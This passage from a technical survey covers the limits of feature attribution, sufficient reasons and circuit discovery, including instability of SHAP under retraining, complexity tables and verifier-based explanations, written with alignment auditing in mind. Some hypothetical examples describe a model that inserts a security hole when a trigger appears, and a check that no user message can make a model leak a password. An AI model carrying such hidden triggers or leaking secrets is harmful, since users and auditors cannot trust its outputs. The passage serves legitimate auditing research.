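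$$\left[-\frac{\delta^2-\tau}{2\delta},\ \frac{\delta^2-\tau}{2\delta}\right]$$

The conflict comes from users who could gain enough by moving in either direction. If users could move by only 0.5, nobody strictly between −0.25 and 0.25 could gain enough, and the attribution could pass through zero there without harm. The full theorem shows that for almost any measure of benefit that depends on the model's output before and after the change, some continuous model creates the conflict.

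Van Erven's failed attempts to get a photo accepted for a Dutch transport card inspired a test of existing attribution methods. The test used a program that accepts a picture if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. The program rejected a picture in which the two were equally bright. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave every pixel in that picture a score of zero, although darkening the background would have got it accepted.

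Fokkema and colleagues would rather give up robustness than recourse, and they look for ways to limit the loss. If the acceptable inputs form a convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, the nearest acceptable input is always unique and the advice changes smoothly. Linear models meet this condition, but adding a squared feature can break it. A more practical option is to list every direction that works. In the example, users in the middle would be told "left or right", and users close to each other would always share at least one option.

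This theorem matters little to an auditor searching for a change that triggers misbehaviour, who needs a useful direction but doesn't need it to vary continuously with the input. But the theorem does affect how auditors should interpret attributions. A smooth method may give a zero score at a point where several changes would work, so a zero score is poor evidence that nothing nearby matters. And an explanation that changes abruptly between similar inputs may be correct for both, so an auditor should not reject it for that reason alone.

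### One ranking for two thermometers

Retraining a model can also change its explanations, even when the data and the accuracy stay the same. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that a ranking of features by importance cannot always survive retraining. They use three definitions:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the first has the higher score in that model.
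- It is stable if it is the same for every model under consideration.
- It is complete if it never declares a tie. (This is unrelated to the completeness of SHAP, which concerns the sum of the scores.)

Suppose a shop predicts ice-cream sales from two thermometers that always show the same reading. Model A's prediction is ten times the first reading, and Model B's is ten times the second. Their predictions are identical, so they are equally accurate. If SHAP varies the two readings separately, it attributes A's predictions entirely to the first thermometer and B's entirely to the second.

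A complete ranking has to put one thermometer on top, say the first. If the ranking is stable, it also puts the first on top for model B. But the second has the higher score in B, so the ranking is not faithful to B. If the ranking puts the second on top instead, it is not faithful to A for the same reason.

The general proof is the same, with A and B replaced by any two models that score a pair of features in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues call the existence of such models the Rashomon property. Correlation between features makes such models likely, though the proof does not require it. If swapping two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, swapping them inside a trained model produces a second model that has the same expected error but scores the two features in the opposite order.

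Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem in the proof assistant Lean, assuming only that opposing models exist. Their further results, such as formulas for how strongly particular kinds of model favour one feature, depend on additional axioms. The Lean proofs show that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but experiments are needed to establish whether ordinary training produces opposing models. Caraker and colleagues concede in an appendix that the core result is close to a restatement of the Rashomon property, so its practical importance depends almost entirely on those experiments.

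### How often retraining changes the ranking

Caraker and colleagues measure instability by the flip rate, the share of retrained models that disagree with the majority about which of two features matters more, so it cannot exceed 50%. They trained 50 models on measurements of breast tumours with XGBoost, a program that builds many small decision trees in sequence. Two of the features, largest perimeter and largest area, had a correlation of 0.98 and a flip rate of 48%.

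This happens partly because each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, so whichever correlated feature enters first absorbs most of the shared signal. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) describes this as a bias that concentrates SHAP scores on an arbitrary feature. Caraker and colleagues' formula for the size of the bias, $1/(1-\rho^2)$ for a correlation of $\rho$, is only a rough guide. At a correlation of 0.9, it predicts that trees use the favoured feature 5.3 times as often as the other, but in trained models the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5.

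High correlation alone does not cause flips. Another pair of tumour measurements had a correlation of 0.82 but a flip rate of only 2%, because one clearly mattered more than the other. In data from the lender Lending Club, no correlated pair was unstable. Caraker and colleagues' experiments conflict on how large the difference must be to prevent flips. With a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between true effects, one experiment had a flip rate of 48% and another had no flips.

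Neural networks were less stable than trees on the tumour data. Across 20 small networks, 87% of feature pairs had a flip rate above 10%. SHAP samples randomly, but rerunning it on one fixed network made only 11% of pairs unstable, so most of the instability had other causes. Some may have come from the test data, which also changed from run to run. For the tree models, holding the test data fixed cut unstable pairs from 162 to 102.

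In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated the sources of randomness in training by training 100 networks per setting and varying only the initial weights, only the order of the data, or only dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. They compared attributions between networks that gave the same answer to the same input. On tabular data, changing the initial weights generally caused the most disagreement about the top features. On images, the three sources differed less in their effect.

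Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets and found instability in 68% of them, a figure they call conservative. That description is doubtful, because a dataset counted as unstable if just one correlated pair had a measured flip rate above 10%. They calculate that with 20 models per dataset, a pair whose true flip rate is 5% has a measured rate above 10% about 7.5% of the time. A dataset with a hundred such pairs would almost certainly count as unstable if the pairs were independent.

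The evidence on language models is thinner. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned the small model DistilBERT five times and ranked words by how much attention the model paid to them. The order was unstable for 14.5% of pairs of neighbouring words. In the project's online repository, Caraker reports ranking the internal components of ten small transformers trained on children's stories by importance. The average rank correlation between the models was only 0.54. Averaging the scores of attention heads (parallel units within a layer) raised this to 0.98. But the numbering of heads is arbitrary, so the correlation could be low even if two networks contain the same mechanism in differently numbered heads.

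### Ties, averages and disclosure

Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains several models, averages the size of each feature's SHAP scores across them, and treats features as tied when the averages are too close to separate. For each pair they compute

$$Z = \frac{|\bar{\varphi}_j - \bar{\varphi}_k|}{\hat{\sigma}/\sqrt{M}}$$

where $M$ is the number of models and $\hat{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores. A value below 1.96 means a tie. The rule for ties is essential, because the averages for two interchangeable features are almost never exactly equal, and ranking them would still amount to a coin toss.

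On artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate from 18.7% to 3.7%. The two tumour measurements were harder to separate, with a flip rate of 30% at 25 models and zero at 50. The zero means little because there were only 50 models to draw from, so every average of 50 was the same. Caraker and colleagues' formula suggests that about 120 models are needed.

When averaging takes too much computation, the proposed alternative is a report that would name the correlated features, give the estimated flip rate, and state that readers should treat the features as interchangeable. A developer can also remove the randomness from training so that XGBoost returns the same ranking every time, but the ranking is no less arbitrary, since a small change in the data can still reverse it.

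### What the theorem means for one fixed model

An auditor usually examines one trained model, and for that model a ranking can be both faithful and complete. The explanation is useful because people will use that particular model, although *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one arbitrary member of a set of equally good models. If someone puts a heat lamp next to the first thermometer, model A's forecasts go wrong and model B's do not. An auditor of model A needs to know this, but averaging over both models would hide it, as would treating the thermometers as interchangeable.

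The theorem does apply to claims about a training procedure. Suppose a lender retrains its model every month, and half of the models rely more on postcode, which can stand in for race, than on income. An auditor who examines one model has an even chance of missing the problem. If the auditor examines five independently trained models, the chance that none has the problem is about 3%. The same reasoning applies to claims that a training method produces or avoids models with hidden goals. Retraining a credit model 25 times takes little compute, but few auditors could do the same with a large language model.

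Caraker and colleagues go further and call SHAP-based fairness audits a coin flip when a proxy for a protected trait is correlated with a legitimate feature of similar importance. This is true across audits of different retrained models. Two auditors who compute exact scores for the same deployed model with the same baseline will agree, although they may still be unable to tell from the scores how the model would respond to a change in postcode. Their findings no longer apply once the lender retrains the model.

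Retraining can also change the reason an applicant receives for a rejection. In a simulation by Caraker and colleagues with 25 models and five correlated kinds of income, 43% of rejected applicants would have received a different main reason from at least one model. Each reason could be faithful to the model that produced it, but an applicant who acted on it might be assessed by a different model the next time.

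An outside auditor without access to the deployed model might train a substitute and explain that instead. Matching predictions don't guarantee that the explanation also applies to the deployed model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that models of different types can have different SHAP attributions even when their predictions are the same.

### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

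Different attribution methods can also give conflicting results for a fixed model. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) showed that eight popular methods all fit a linear model to the original model around an input. The methods, which include plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and a common version of SHAP, differ in which nearby inputs they consider and how they measure the fit.

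Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the class of simple models and $\ell$ the error of a simple model $g$ at an input $x$. The smallest worst-case error that any simple model can achieve is

$$d(f,\mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_x \ell(f,g,x)$$

Han and colleagues proved that however well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, its error reaches at least $d(f,\mathcal{G})$ somewhere in another. The explanation is itself a simple model, so its error is at least that large at some input, and the second neighbourhood can be any that contains that input. For example, every straight line differs from $x^2$ by at least 0.5 somewhere between −1 and 1. The flat line at zero fits almost perfectly near $x = 0$ but is off by 1 at $x = \pm 1$.

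The theorem places no limit on a linear model, since $d$ is then zero. Günther and colleagues conjecture more broadly that a model can have useful local explanations at every input only if it is already simple.

In practice, this means an auditor should choose the neighbourhood before the method. Two methods that disagree may each be accurate for the inputs they use, for instance if one deletes words from a prompt and the other replaces them with synonyms.

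## Finding the smallest set of inputs that settles a decision

An attribution score can leave its reader unsure what the model would do on any other input. A sufficient reason is more definite because it identifies a set of inputs whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the other inputs take. Every decision has a sufficient reason, since the full set of inputs always settles it, but finding a short one, or even checking that a proposed one is sufficient, can take far too many steps.

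Suppose a model outputs the majority vote of three bits. On the input (1, 1, 0), the first two bits settle the result, as with the three judges earlier. No single bit is enough. If only the first bit is fixed, the other two could both be 0, and the result would then be 0. On the input (1, 1, 1), any two bits settle the result. A decision can therefore have several smallest sets of features that settle it, and a feature missing from one of these sets may still matter.

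Each free bit doubles the number of completions. With 101 voters, the smallest reason for a yes contains 51 votes and leaves 50 free, which gives $2^{50}$ completions. A computer that checks a billion per second would need 13 days to check them all. For a majority vote, it is enough to check the worst completion, in which every free voter says no. If the result is still yes, no other completion can change it. In a deep network, the effect of one input can depend on all the others, so the worst completion is rarely obvious.

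### Which models are easy to explain

Barceló and colleagues studied three questions about a model's decision: how few features must change to flip it, what its smallest sufficient reason is, and, if some features keep their values, how many ways of filling in the rest give the output 1. They also considered the easier task of checking a proposed sufficient reason.

They compared three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs: linear models, decision diagrams, and multilayer networks with ReLU neurons. A linear model compares a weighted sum of its features with a threshold. A decision diagram is a flowchart of questions about single features, in which each feature appears at most once on any path. Decision trees are a special case. In the table, "complete" means that the problem belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

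| Question | Linear models | Decision diagrams | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that flips the decision | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Check a proposed sufficient reason | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | polynomial time | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Count of completions | #P-complete | polynomial time | #P-complete |

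Linear models are easy in the first three rows because an algorithm can sort their features by how strongly each supports the decision, then flip the top few to find the smallest change, or fix the top few to find the smallest reason. Counting completions is hard for linear models only when the weights have many digits, and even then an efficient algorithm can approximate the count closely. For decision diagrams, an algorithm can count completions by working up from the ends of the flowchart, but finding the smallest reason is hard. Neither of these simple models is easier to explain than the other in every respect, but networks are at least as hard as both in every row.

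The proof that finding the smallest change is hard uses the museum curator's problem of guarding every corridor with at most $k$ guards. Each junction gets an input bit, which is 1 if a guard stands there. Barceló and colleagues use logic gates to build a network that outputs 1 exactly when every corridor has a guard at one or both ends. With no guards, all the bits are 0 and so is the output. Any change of at most $k$ bits that flips this output gives a way to guard the museum with at most $k$ guards. A fast algorithm for finding the smallest change would therefore also solve the curator's problem quickly.

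A single hidden layer is enough for this argument. For each corridor between junctions $u$ and $v$, one neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_u - x_v)$, which is 1 if the corridor is unguarded and 0 otherwise. The network's output is

$$f(x) = \mathrm{step}\Bigl(-\sum_{(u,v)} \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_u - x_v)\Bigr)$$

where step returns 1 if its argument is at least zero and 0 otherwise. With one neuron per condition, the same design can evaluate any logical formula that consists of a list of "or" conditions. Suppose such a formula is false on some input. The empty set is a sufficient reason for that output exactly when no input makes the formula true, so checking a reason is also hard with one hidden layer.

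Small changes are probably not always easy to find, even though the curator's problem is fixed-parameter tractable. Barceló and colleagues show that for networks with six layers, finding them is already hard for a class that theorists believe lies outside fixed-parameter tractability, even if the weights have few digits. Under a standard assumption about such classes, the problem is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six.

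### Global reasons and realistic inputs

These questions all concern local explanations, which Bassan, Amir and Katz compared with global ones in 2024. A global sufficient set settles the output for every input, so it must contain every feature that ever makes a difference, and the smallest such set is unique. To prove that a feature belongs in it, it is enough to find two inputs that differ only in that feature and get different outputs. Deciding whether $k$ features are enough is therefore in coNP, a level below the local version for networks. But the answer is often less useful. For a language model, a global set would contain nearly every feature, because almost any word can matter in some prompt.

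Another objection to sufficient reasons is that many completions are nonsense, such as images made of random pixels. In 2024, Amir, Bassan and Katz studied explanations restricted to realistic inputs. The restriction can shorten a reason, but it requires a second model to identify realistic inputs, and this can make an easy problem hard. Suppose a classifier outputs the first bit of its input, and the input being explained starts with 0. The second model accepts every input that starts with 0, but accepts one that starts with 1 only if the remaining bits satisfy a certain formula. The empty set is a sufficient reason only if no accepted input starts with 1, so checking it requires finding out whether the formula has a solution.

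### Ensembles and additive models

An ensemble is a group of models that vote. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) showed that voting can make simple models hard to explain. Checking whether a set of inputs is a sufficient reason takes polynomial time for one decision tree or one linear model, but it is coNP-complete for ensembles of either, even if each member is small.

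Two linear models are enough to cause this hardness. Suppose each input bit determines whether a number is included in a sum. One model outputs yes if the sum is at least some target, and the other outputs yes if it is at most that target. Both output yes only when the sum equals the target, and deciding whether any selection of the numbers adds up to the target is NP-hard. With five linear models, finding the smallest sufficient reason is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete.

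Tree ensembles are easier to explain when they have few trees. With $k$ trees of at most $m$ leaves (endpoints) each, the algorithms for most of these questions take about $m^k$ steps. That is about a million steps for three trees with 100 leaves each, but about $10^{90}$ for a hundred trees with eight leaves each. A developer who wants explanations with guarantees should therefore prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones.

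A neural additive model passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the results. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that if each feature can take only a few values, an algorithm can find the smallest sufficient reason in polynomial time, even though the same problem is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete for ordinary networks. The algorithm can try every value of each feature separately, rank the features by how far each could push the sum towards the opposite decision, and fix the top ones, as with a linear model. If the features vary continuously, even finding the worst value of one feature is hard, because it means searching all the inputs of a small network.

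### Why exact SHAP values are hard to compute

SHAP scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the average output. Suppose the model answers 0 or 1 and the baseline consists of $d$ independent coin tosses. Anyone with all the exact scores for an input $x$ can then work out how many of the $2^d$ possible inputs get the output 1:

$$\#\{z : f(z) = 1\} = 2^d\Bigl(f(x) - \sum_{j=1}^{d} \phi_j(x)\Bigr)$$

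Exact SHAP is therefore at least as hard as counting. It takes polynomial time for a single decision tree, where counting is easy, but is #P-hard for tree ensembles and neural networks. The difficulty also depends on what the model outputs. For additive models whose features take few values, exact SHAP takes polynomial time if the model returns the sum, but is #P-complete if the model returns only whether the sum passes a threshold.

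In practice this hardness matters little to users, because they can estimate SHAP scores by sampling. For each sample, they draw a random baseline and a random order of the features, then record how the output changes when the feature of interest is added to those before it in the order. For a yes-or-no model, about 3,000 samples give the score to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, however many features there are. Computing exact scores would not solve the larger problem with SHAP, because the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to exact scores.

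### Provable reasons for trained networks

Researchers use verifiers to compute provable reasons. A verifier takes a network and a set of allowed inputs, and tries either to prove that the network gives them all the same output or to find an input that gets a different one. The usual algorithm starts with every feature in the reason and tests the features one at a time by letting each one vary. If the verifier proves that the decision still holds, the feature stays free to vary. Otherwise, it returns to the reason.

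This takes one call to the verifier per feature, but it may miss the smallest reason. For example, the smallest reason for the output of the rule "$x_1$, or both $x_2$ and $x_3$" on the input (1, 1, 1) is $x_1$ alone. An algorithm that frees $x_1$ first will end with $x_2$ and $x_3$, because it cannot then free either one.

Most of these methods for images also weaken the claim by letting free pixels move only slightly from their original values, so the reason may not hold under larger changes. In its experiments, *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) limited changes to 0.01 for handwritten digits and traffic signs and 0.001 for small photographs, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 1.

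Their method speeds up the checks by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network returns a range guaranteed to contain the original network's output, so a reason that holds for the smaller network also holds for the original. If the proof fails and the verifier finds no real counterexample, the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. This cut the average time per image from 208 to 122 seconds for a digit classifier with 1,400 hidden neurons, and from 23,504 to 10,235 seconds, still almost three hours, for a traffic-sign classifier.

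In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) explained decisions by networks with up to about 230,000 ReLUs and 17.2 million parameters. Their method reuses work from one check in the next and looks for counterexamples near earlier ones. On handwritten digits, the average time per image was 48 seconds for a network with 100 ReLUs, 10 minutes for one with about 25,000, and 74 minutes for the largest, which they tested on only three images. Researchers had trained the two larger networks to be provably resistant to small input changes, so ordinary networks of the same size may be harder to explain.

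The reasons for the largest network were also long, averaging 457 of the 784 pixels. For 207 of these the verifier found a change that flipped the decision, and for the other 249 or so it ran out of time. De Palma and colleagues report the two groups separately because an undecided pixel may not belong in the reason. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, use bounds on the network's output to discard irrelevant pixels instead of testing pixels in a fixed order. They report shorter reasons and faster runs than an earlier method on medium to large networks.

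Restricting the architecture can yield shorter reasons. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) ranks the features by running the verifier on each small component of the network, then uses binary search to find how many features must be fixed. This gives a reason with the fewest possible features. On breast-cancer data, it contained 4 features on average and took 36 seconds to compute. The one-at-a-time algorithm, which guarantees only that no single feature can be removed, returned about 16 features in over ten minutes. On a set of credit applications, the new method's reasons were also shorter (5.6 features against 9.5) but took longer to compute (318 seconds against 250).

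All of these networks are tiny compared with language models. Llama-3.1-8B, itself small by current standards, has about 8 billion parameters, more than 400 times as many as the largest network of De Palma and colleagues. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* includes one language test, which took less than a second per explanation, but it used a small classifier with few nonlinear units and allowed only small shifts in the numerical representation of a sentence. An attacker who replaces a word can shift that representation much further.

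### What an auditor needs from a reason

An alignment auditor seldom needs the smallest set of inputs that settles a decision. Suppose a model inserts a security hole when given a 200-token prompt, and the auditor wants to know which part of the prompt is responsible. The auditor can delete one token at a time, rerun the model, and keep each deletion if the hole still appears. This takes about 200 runs and may leave a much shorter prompt that still produces the hole. If the auditor has an eight-word trigger, it does not matter whether a six-word one exists. The auditor also does not need to prove that these words trigger the behaviour in every context, because one confirmed prompt is enough to show that the model has the behaviour.

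To show that a model never does something, an auditor does need a sufficient reason. Suppose a developer claims that, under a certain system prompt, no user message can make the model reveal a password. The developer is claiming that the system prompt is a sufficient reason for the model to keep the password secret. The auditor doesn't need the shortest such prompt, so the $\Sigma_2^p$-hardness of finding smallest reasons is irrelevant. But the auditor still has to check the claim, which is coNP-complete for neural networks, as it is for other safety properties that must hold on every input.

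The alternative is to sample completions. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{47}$ possible messages of ten tokens. If 3,000 random messages produce no leak, the leak rate is unlikely to exceed one in a thousand, but about $10^{44}$ messages could still cause one. Barceló and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can estimate the number of completions with a given output to within a small percentage for every network. Such an estimate would have to distinguish zero leaking messages from one, which is necessary to show that no message causes a leak.

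In experiments, reasons found by sampling often had exceptions. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* tested anchors, which are rules that hold for a large share of sampled inputs. The anchors were sufficient for 25% of digits, 17% of traffic signs and 3% of photographs, even though the free pixels could change only slightly. In their study of neural additive models, Bassan and colleagues replaced each call to the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. On two credit datasets, the verifier could confirm only 31% and 25% of the resulting reasons. These reasons were also shorter, as expected if sampling misses features that matter only at a few values.

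A sampled reason fails these tests if it has even one exception, so the tests do not measure how often it would mislead someone on ordinary inputs. Sampling was much faster, taking five to seven seconds per reason on the two credit datasets, compared with roughly two to five minutes with the verifier.

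## Finding the smallest circuit behind a behaviour

A circuit keeps part of the network and switches off the rest, much as a sufficient reason fixes part of the input and lets the rest vary. We can again ask whether a small one exists and how long it takes to find. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) answered these questions for multilayer ReLU networks, treating each neuron as a separate component, in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They proved that finding the smallest circuit is hard in almost every version of the problem, and that approximating it is hard too. They also described a kind of circuit with weaker requirements, which an algorithm can find after a few tests.

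### Kinds of circuit

A toy network from *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) helps to tell the kinds apart. Its input is two bits, and it has six components:

| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| $v_1$ | the second bit |
| $v_2$ and $v_3$ | the first bit |
| $v_4$ and $v_5$ | 1 if the two bits differ, otherwise 0 |
| $v_6$ | always 0 |

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its components are 1, and 0 otherwise. The components $v_2$ and $v_3$ cancel out, as do $v_4$ and $v_5$, so the network always returns the second bit.

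A sufficient circuit gives the same output as the full network when everything outside it is off. Here $v_1$ is sufficient on its own. $v_2$ and $v_4$ are also sufficient together, because the first bit and the difference between the bits determine the second bit. A sufficient circuit is minimal if no smaller circuit inside it is sufficient, and minimum if no other sufficient circuit has fewer components. The pair $v_2$ and $v_4$ is minimal, since neither is sufficient alone, but the minimum circuit is $v_1$.

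A necessary circuit shares at least one component with every sufficient circuit, so removing it breaks them all. The component $v_1$ alone is not a necessary circuit, because $v_2$ and $v_4$ form a sufficient circuit without it, but $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ together are. Switching off $v_1$ alone is still enough to break the full network. The output becomes 0 for every input, even though $v_2$ and $v_4$ would give the right answer if $v_3$ and $v_5$ were off too.

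Patched circuits are defined using activation patching. Suppose a model inserts a security hole into code when the prompt names a certain company. An auditor records the activations on a prompt $y$ that contains the name, then runs the model on several prompts without it. A set of neurons is a patched circuit if the auditor can make the model insert the hole on all of those prompts by giving the neurons in the set their values from $y$ and keeping every other neuron at its value from the prompt without the name.

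All these circuits can be local, for given inputs, or global, for all possible inputs.

### Why the search is hard

A network of 12 neurons has $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, and a computer can test them all in an instant. With 300 neurons there are about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Looking only for small circuits does not help much, since there are about $10^{192}$ ways to choose forty neurons from a million. The main results of Adolfi and colleagues show that, if P ≠ NP, no clever method always avoids this explosion:

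| Task | Given inputs | All possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of at most $k$ neurons | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Find a minimal sufficient circuit of at most $k$ neurons | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most $k$ neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a patched circuit of at most $k$ neurons | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a necessary circuit of at most $k$ neurons | NP-hard | NP-hard |
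| Count the sufficient circuits of at most $k$ neurons | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | polynomial time | open |

Finding a local sufficient circuit is in NP because checking a proposed circuit takes one run per input. A researcher can therefore translate the search into a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, which may succeed in practice. A global sufficient circuit must work for every input, which puts the problem of finding one on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, where no efficient translation into SAT is known.

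The proof for sufficient circuits starts from the clique problem. For example, a party might have five guests and six pairs of friends, and the problem is to decide whether any three guests are all friends with one another. This becomes a question about circuits in a network with one input neuron that sends out a 1, five guest neurons that copy it, and six friendship neurons. Each friendship neuron is an AND gate, active only if both friends' neurons are active. The output neuron returns 1 if at least three friendship neurons are active. The full network has 13 neurons and outputs 1.

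Now ask for a sufficient circuit of at most eight neurons. It must include the input neuron, the output neuron and at least three friendship neurons, which leaves room for at most three guests. Three friendships among three guests mean that all three are friends with one another. Conversely, any such trio gives a sufficient circuit of exactly eight neurons. For a clique of $k$ guests the limit becomes

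$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2} + k + 2$$

so a fast way to find small circuits would also be a fast way to find cliques.

This network has only four layers, and every connection has a weight of 1, so the problem is hard even for shallow networks with simple weights. It also remains hard when the circuit must be tiny, because it is W[1]-hard with network depth and circuit size together as parameters. It is fixed-parameter tractable in the total number of neurons, but only because an algorithm can then try every subset of neurons.

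Adolfi and colleagues also considered algorithms that settle for less than a perfect answer every time. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm for the smallest sufficient circuit can offer any of these five guarantees:

- The circuit is at most a fixed number of neurons larger than the minimum.
- The circuit is within any percentage of the minimum that the user chooses, with smaller percentages taking longer.
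- The answer is correct for all but a small number of networks.
- The answer is correct with high probability for every network.
- The answer is always correct, and the algorithm is fast with high probability.

These results rule out less than they seem to. Ruling out the second guarantee does not by itself rule out an algorithm whose circuits are never more than twice the minimum size, although for necessary circuits the proofs do rule out every such fixed factor. The third guarantee permits a number of exceptions that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, while the number of possible networks grows exponentially. A tool that fails on one network in a million would make far too many mistakes to meet this guarantee, so ruling out the guarantee does not rule out such a tool, which most auditors would be very happy to have.

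All five guarantees also require the circuit to match the network's output exactly. Researchers who study language models usually accept a circuit that recovers most of the behaviour, often 80% of it. Adolfi and colleagues leave approximate matching to future work, so their theorems do not establish how hard it is to find a small circuit that only approximates the output.

### A circuit with one known breaking point

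In a minimal circuit, every neuron is a breaking point, meaning the circuit stops working without it. A quasi-minimal circuit is a sufficient circuit with at least one known breaking point, and its other neurons may or may not be breaking points.

The algorithm for finding one is a binary search. For a network with 1,024 neurons and one input, it works as follows:

1. Rank the neurons from least to most important by any convenient measure, such as gradients.
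2. Switch off the 512 lowest-ranked neurons and run the network.
3. If the output is unchanged, switch off the next 256 as well. If it has changed, switch the last 256 of the 512 back on.
4. Run the network again and repeat with steps of 128, 64 and so on, down to 1.

The search starts with a working network, which has every neuron on, and a failing one, which has every neuron off. Each test halves the number of neurons by which the two differ, so after ten tests they differ by only one. The algorithm returns the working network as the circuit and that neuron as its breaking point, meaning that the circuit fails without it. Trying every subset of neurons would take about $10^{308}$ tests.

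The circuit can still be large. If the ranking wrongly puts an indispensable neuron last, every test fails and the algorithm returns the whole network. A good ranking makes a small circuit more likely but cannot guarantee one. The same search finds quasi-minimal patched circuits, which include a neuron whose patch is essential to the effect.

Adolfi and colleagues think that popular discovery tools succeed because they solve this easier problem. Their example is ACDC, which Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023. It tries removing a network's components one at a time, and puts a component back if removing it changes the behaviour more than a little. Since ACDC runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to solve an NP-hard problem in general. But whenever it puts a component back, it has found a breaking point of the circuit it holds at that moment. This would explain why such tools often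 return useful circuits that contain superfluous parts.

The toy network shows how greedy removal gets stuck. A tool that removes one component at a time can drop $v_6$, but removing any one of the other five changes the output. It therefore returns five components, although $v_1$ alone is enough. Binary search removes components in blocks and can find a smaller circuit here. If it switches off $v_4$, $v_5$ and $v_6$ together, the remaining three still give the same output.

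Hadad and colleagues compared how much computation these searches need. One greedy pass takes one test per component, or 1,024 tests for 1,024 components. Repeating the pass until no single component can be removed takes up to about half a million tests, and the result may still not be minimal, as in the toy network. Greedy removal finds a minimal circuit in one pass if adding components never breaks a working circuit. The toy network doesn't meet this condition, because $v_1$ works alone but fails when $v_2$ is added.

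### Whether trained networks are hard cases

Adolfi and colleagues focus on the worst case because, they argue, little is known about the circuit problems that trained networks pose. Worst-case analysis shows which problems an algorithm can solve without extra assumptions about the network. They also argue that real problems are at least as hard as the theory suggests, because in experiments existing tools often produce circuits that are unfaithful, needlessly large or different from one method to the next. They concede that trained networks may have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, such as many redundant copies of the same mechanism. General-purpose tools might then work well, but Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this.

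That evidence is indirect, because a tool can return a poor circuit by estimating effects crudely or averaging over dissimilar examples, even if a better circuit would be easy to find. To measure how hard the search is, a researcher needs to know the size of the smallest circuit.

Hadad and colleagues found a way to put a lower bound on the size of the smallest working circuit in small image classifiers. They look for blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every working circuit must include at least one. No working circuit can therefore be smaller than the smallest collection that includes a component from every blocking set. Computing this bound is itself NP-hard, but solvers can often do it. With blocking sets of at most three components, the bound sometimes equalled the size of the circuit that greedy removal had found, which proves that no smaller circuit exists in those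 cases. However, the networks were far smaller than language models.

### Circuits with proofs

Hadad and colleagues also wanted circuits that provably work on more than a list of test inputs. Their main guarantee is that the circuit's output stays within a fixed tolerance of the full network's for every input within a small distance of the given ones. A second guarantee covers the neurons outside the circuit, which researchers usually set to zero or to their average values. The circuit must instead work for every combination of values those neurons can take across a range of inputs.

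Researchers use a verifier to prove such claims, as they do for sufficient reasons. A verifier normally examines one network, so they join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. The verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than the tolerance. Greedy removal drops a component only if this proof succeeds for the circuit without that component.

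The following table compares the method with the same greedy search using tests on sampled inputs. Circuit sizes are in neurons for the handwritten digits and in filters (groups of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image) for the rest. The last column gives the share of circuits found by sampling that stayed within the tolerance for all nearby inputs, as all circuits with a proof do.

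| Task | Size with sampling | Size with proof | Time with sampling | Time with proof | Sampled circuits that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.2 s | 50 min | 46.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.3 s | 10 min | 19.2% |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.1 s | 17 min | 27.6% |
| Aircraft taxiing | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 3 min | 9.5% |

Requiring proofs adds only a few components to a circuit but makes the search thousands of times slower. Proving the second guarantee took 3 to 90 minutes per circuit. Between 33% and 63% of circuits found by ordinary zero or average patching met that guarantee. As with sampled reasons, a single exception makes a circuit fail.

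The strictest version of the method requires both guarantees together. In this version, if the ranges of inputs and activations meet certain conditions, adding components to a working circuit never breaks it, so one greedy pass always ends with a minimal circuit. A stricter standard of faithfulness can therefore make a minimal circuit easier to find. However, Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier the method depends on cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models.

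### When the prompts change

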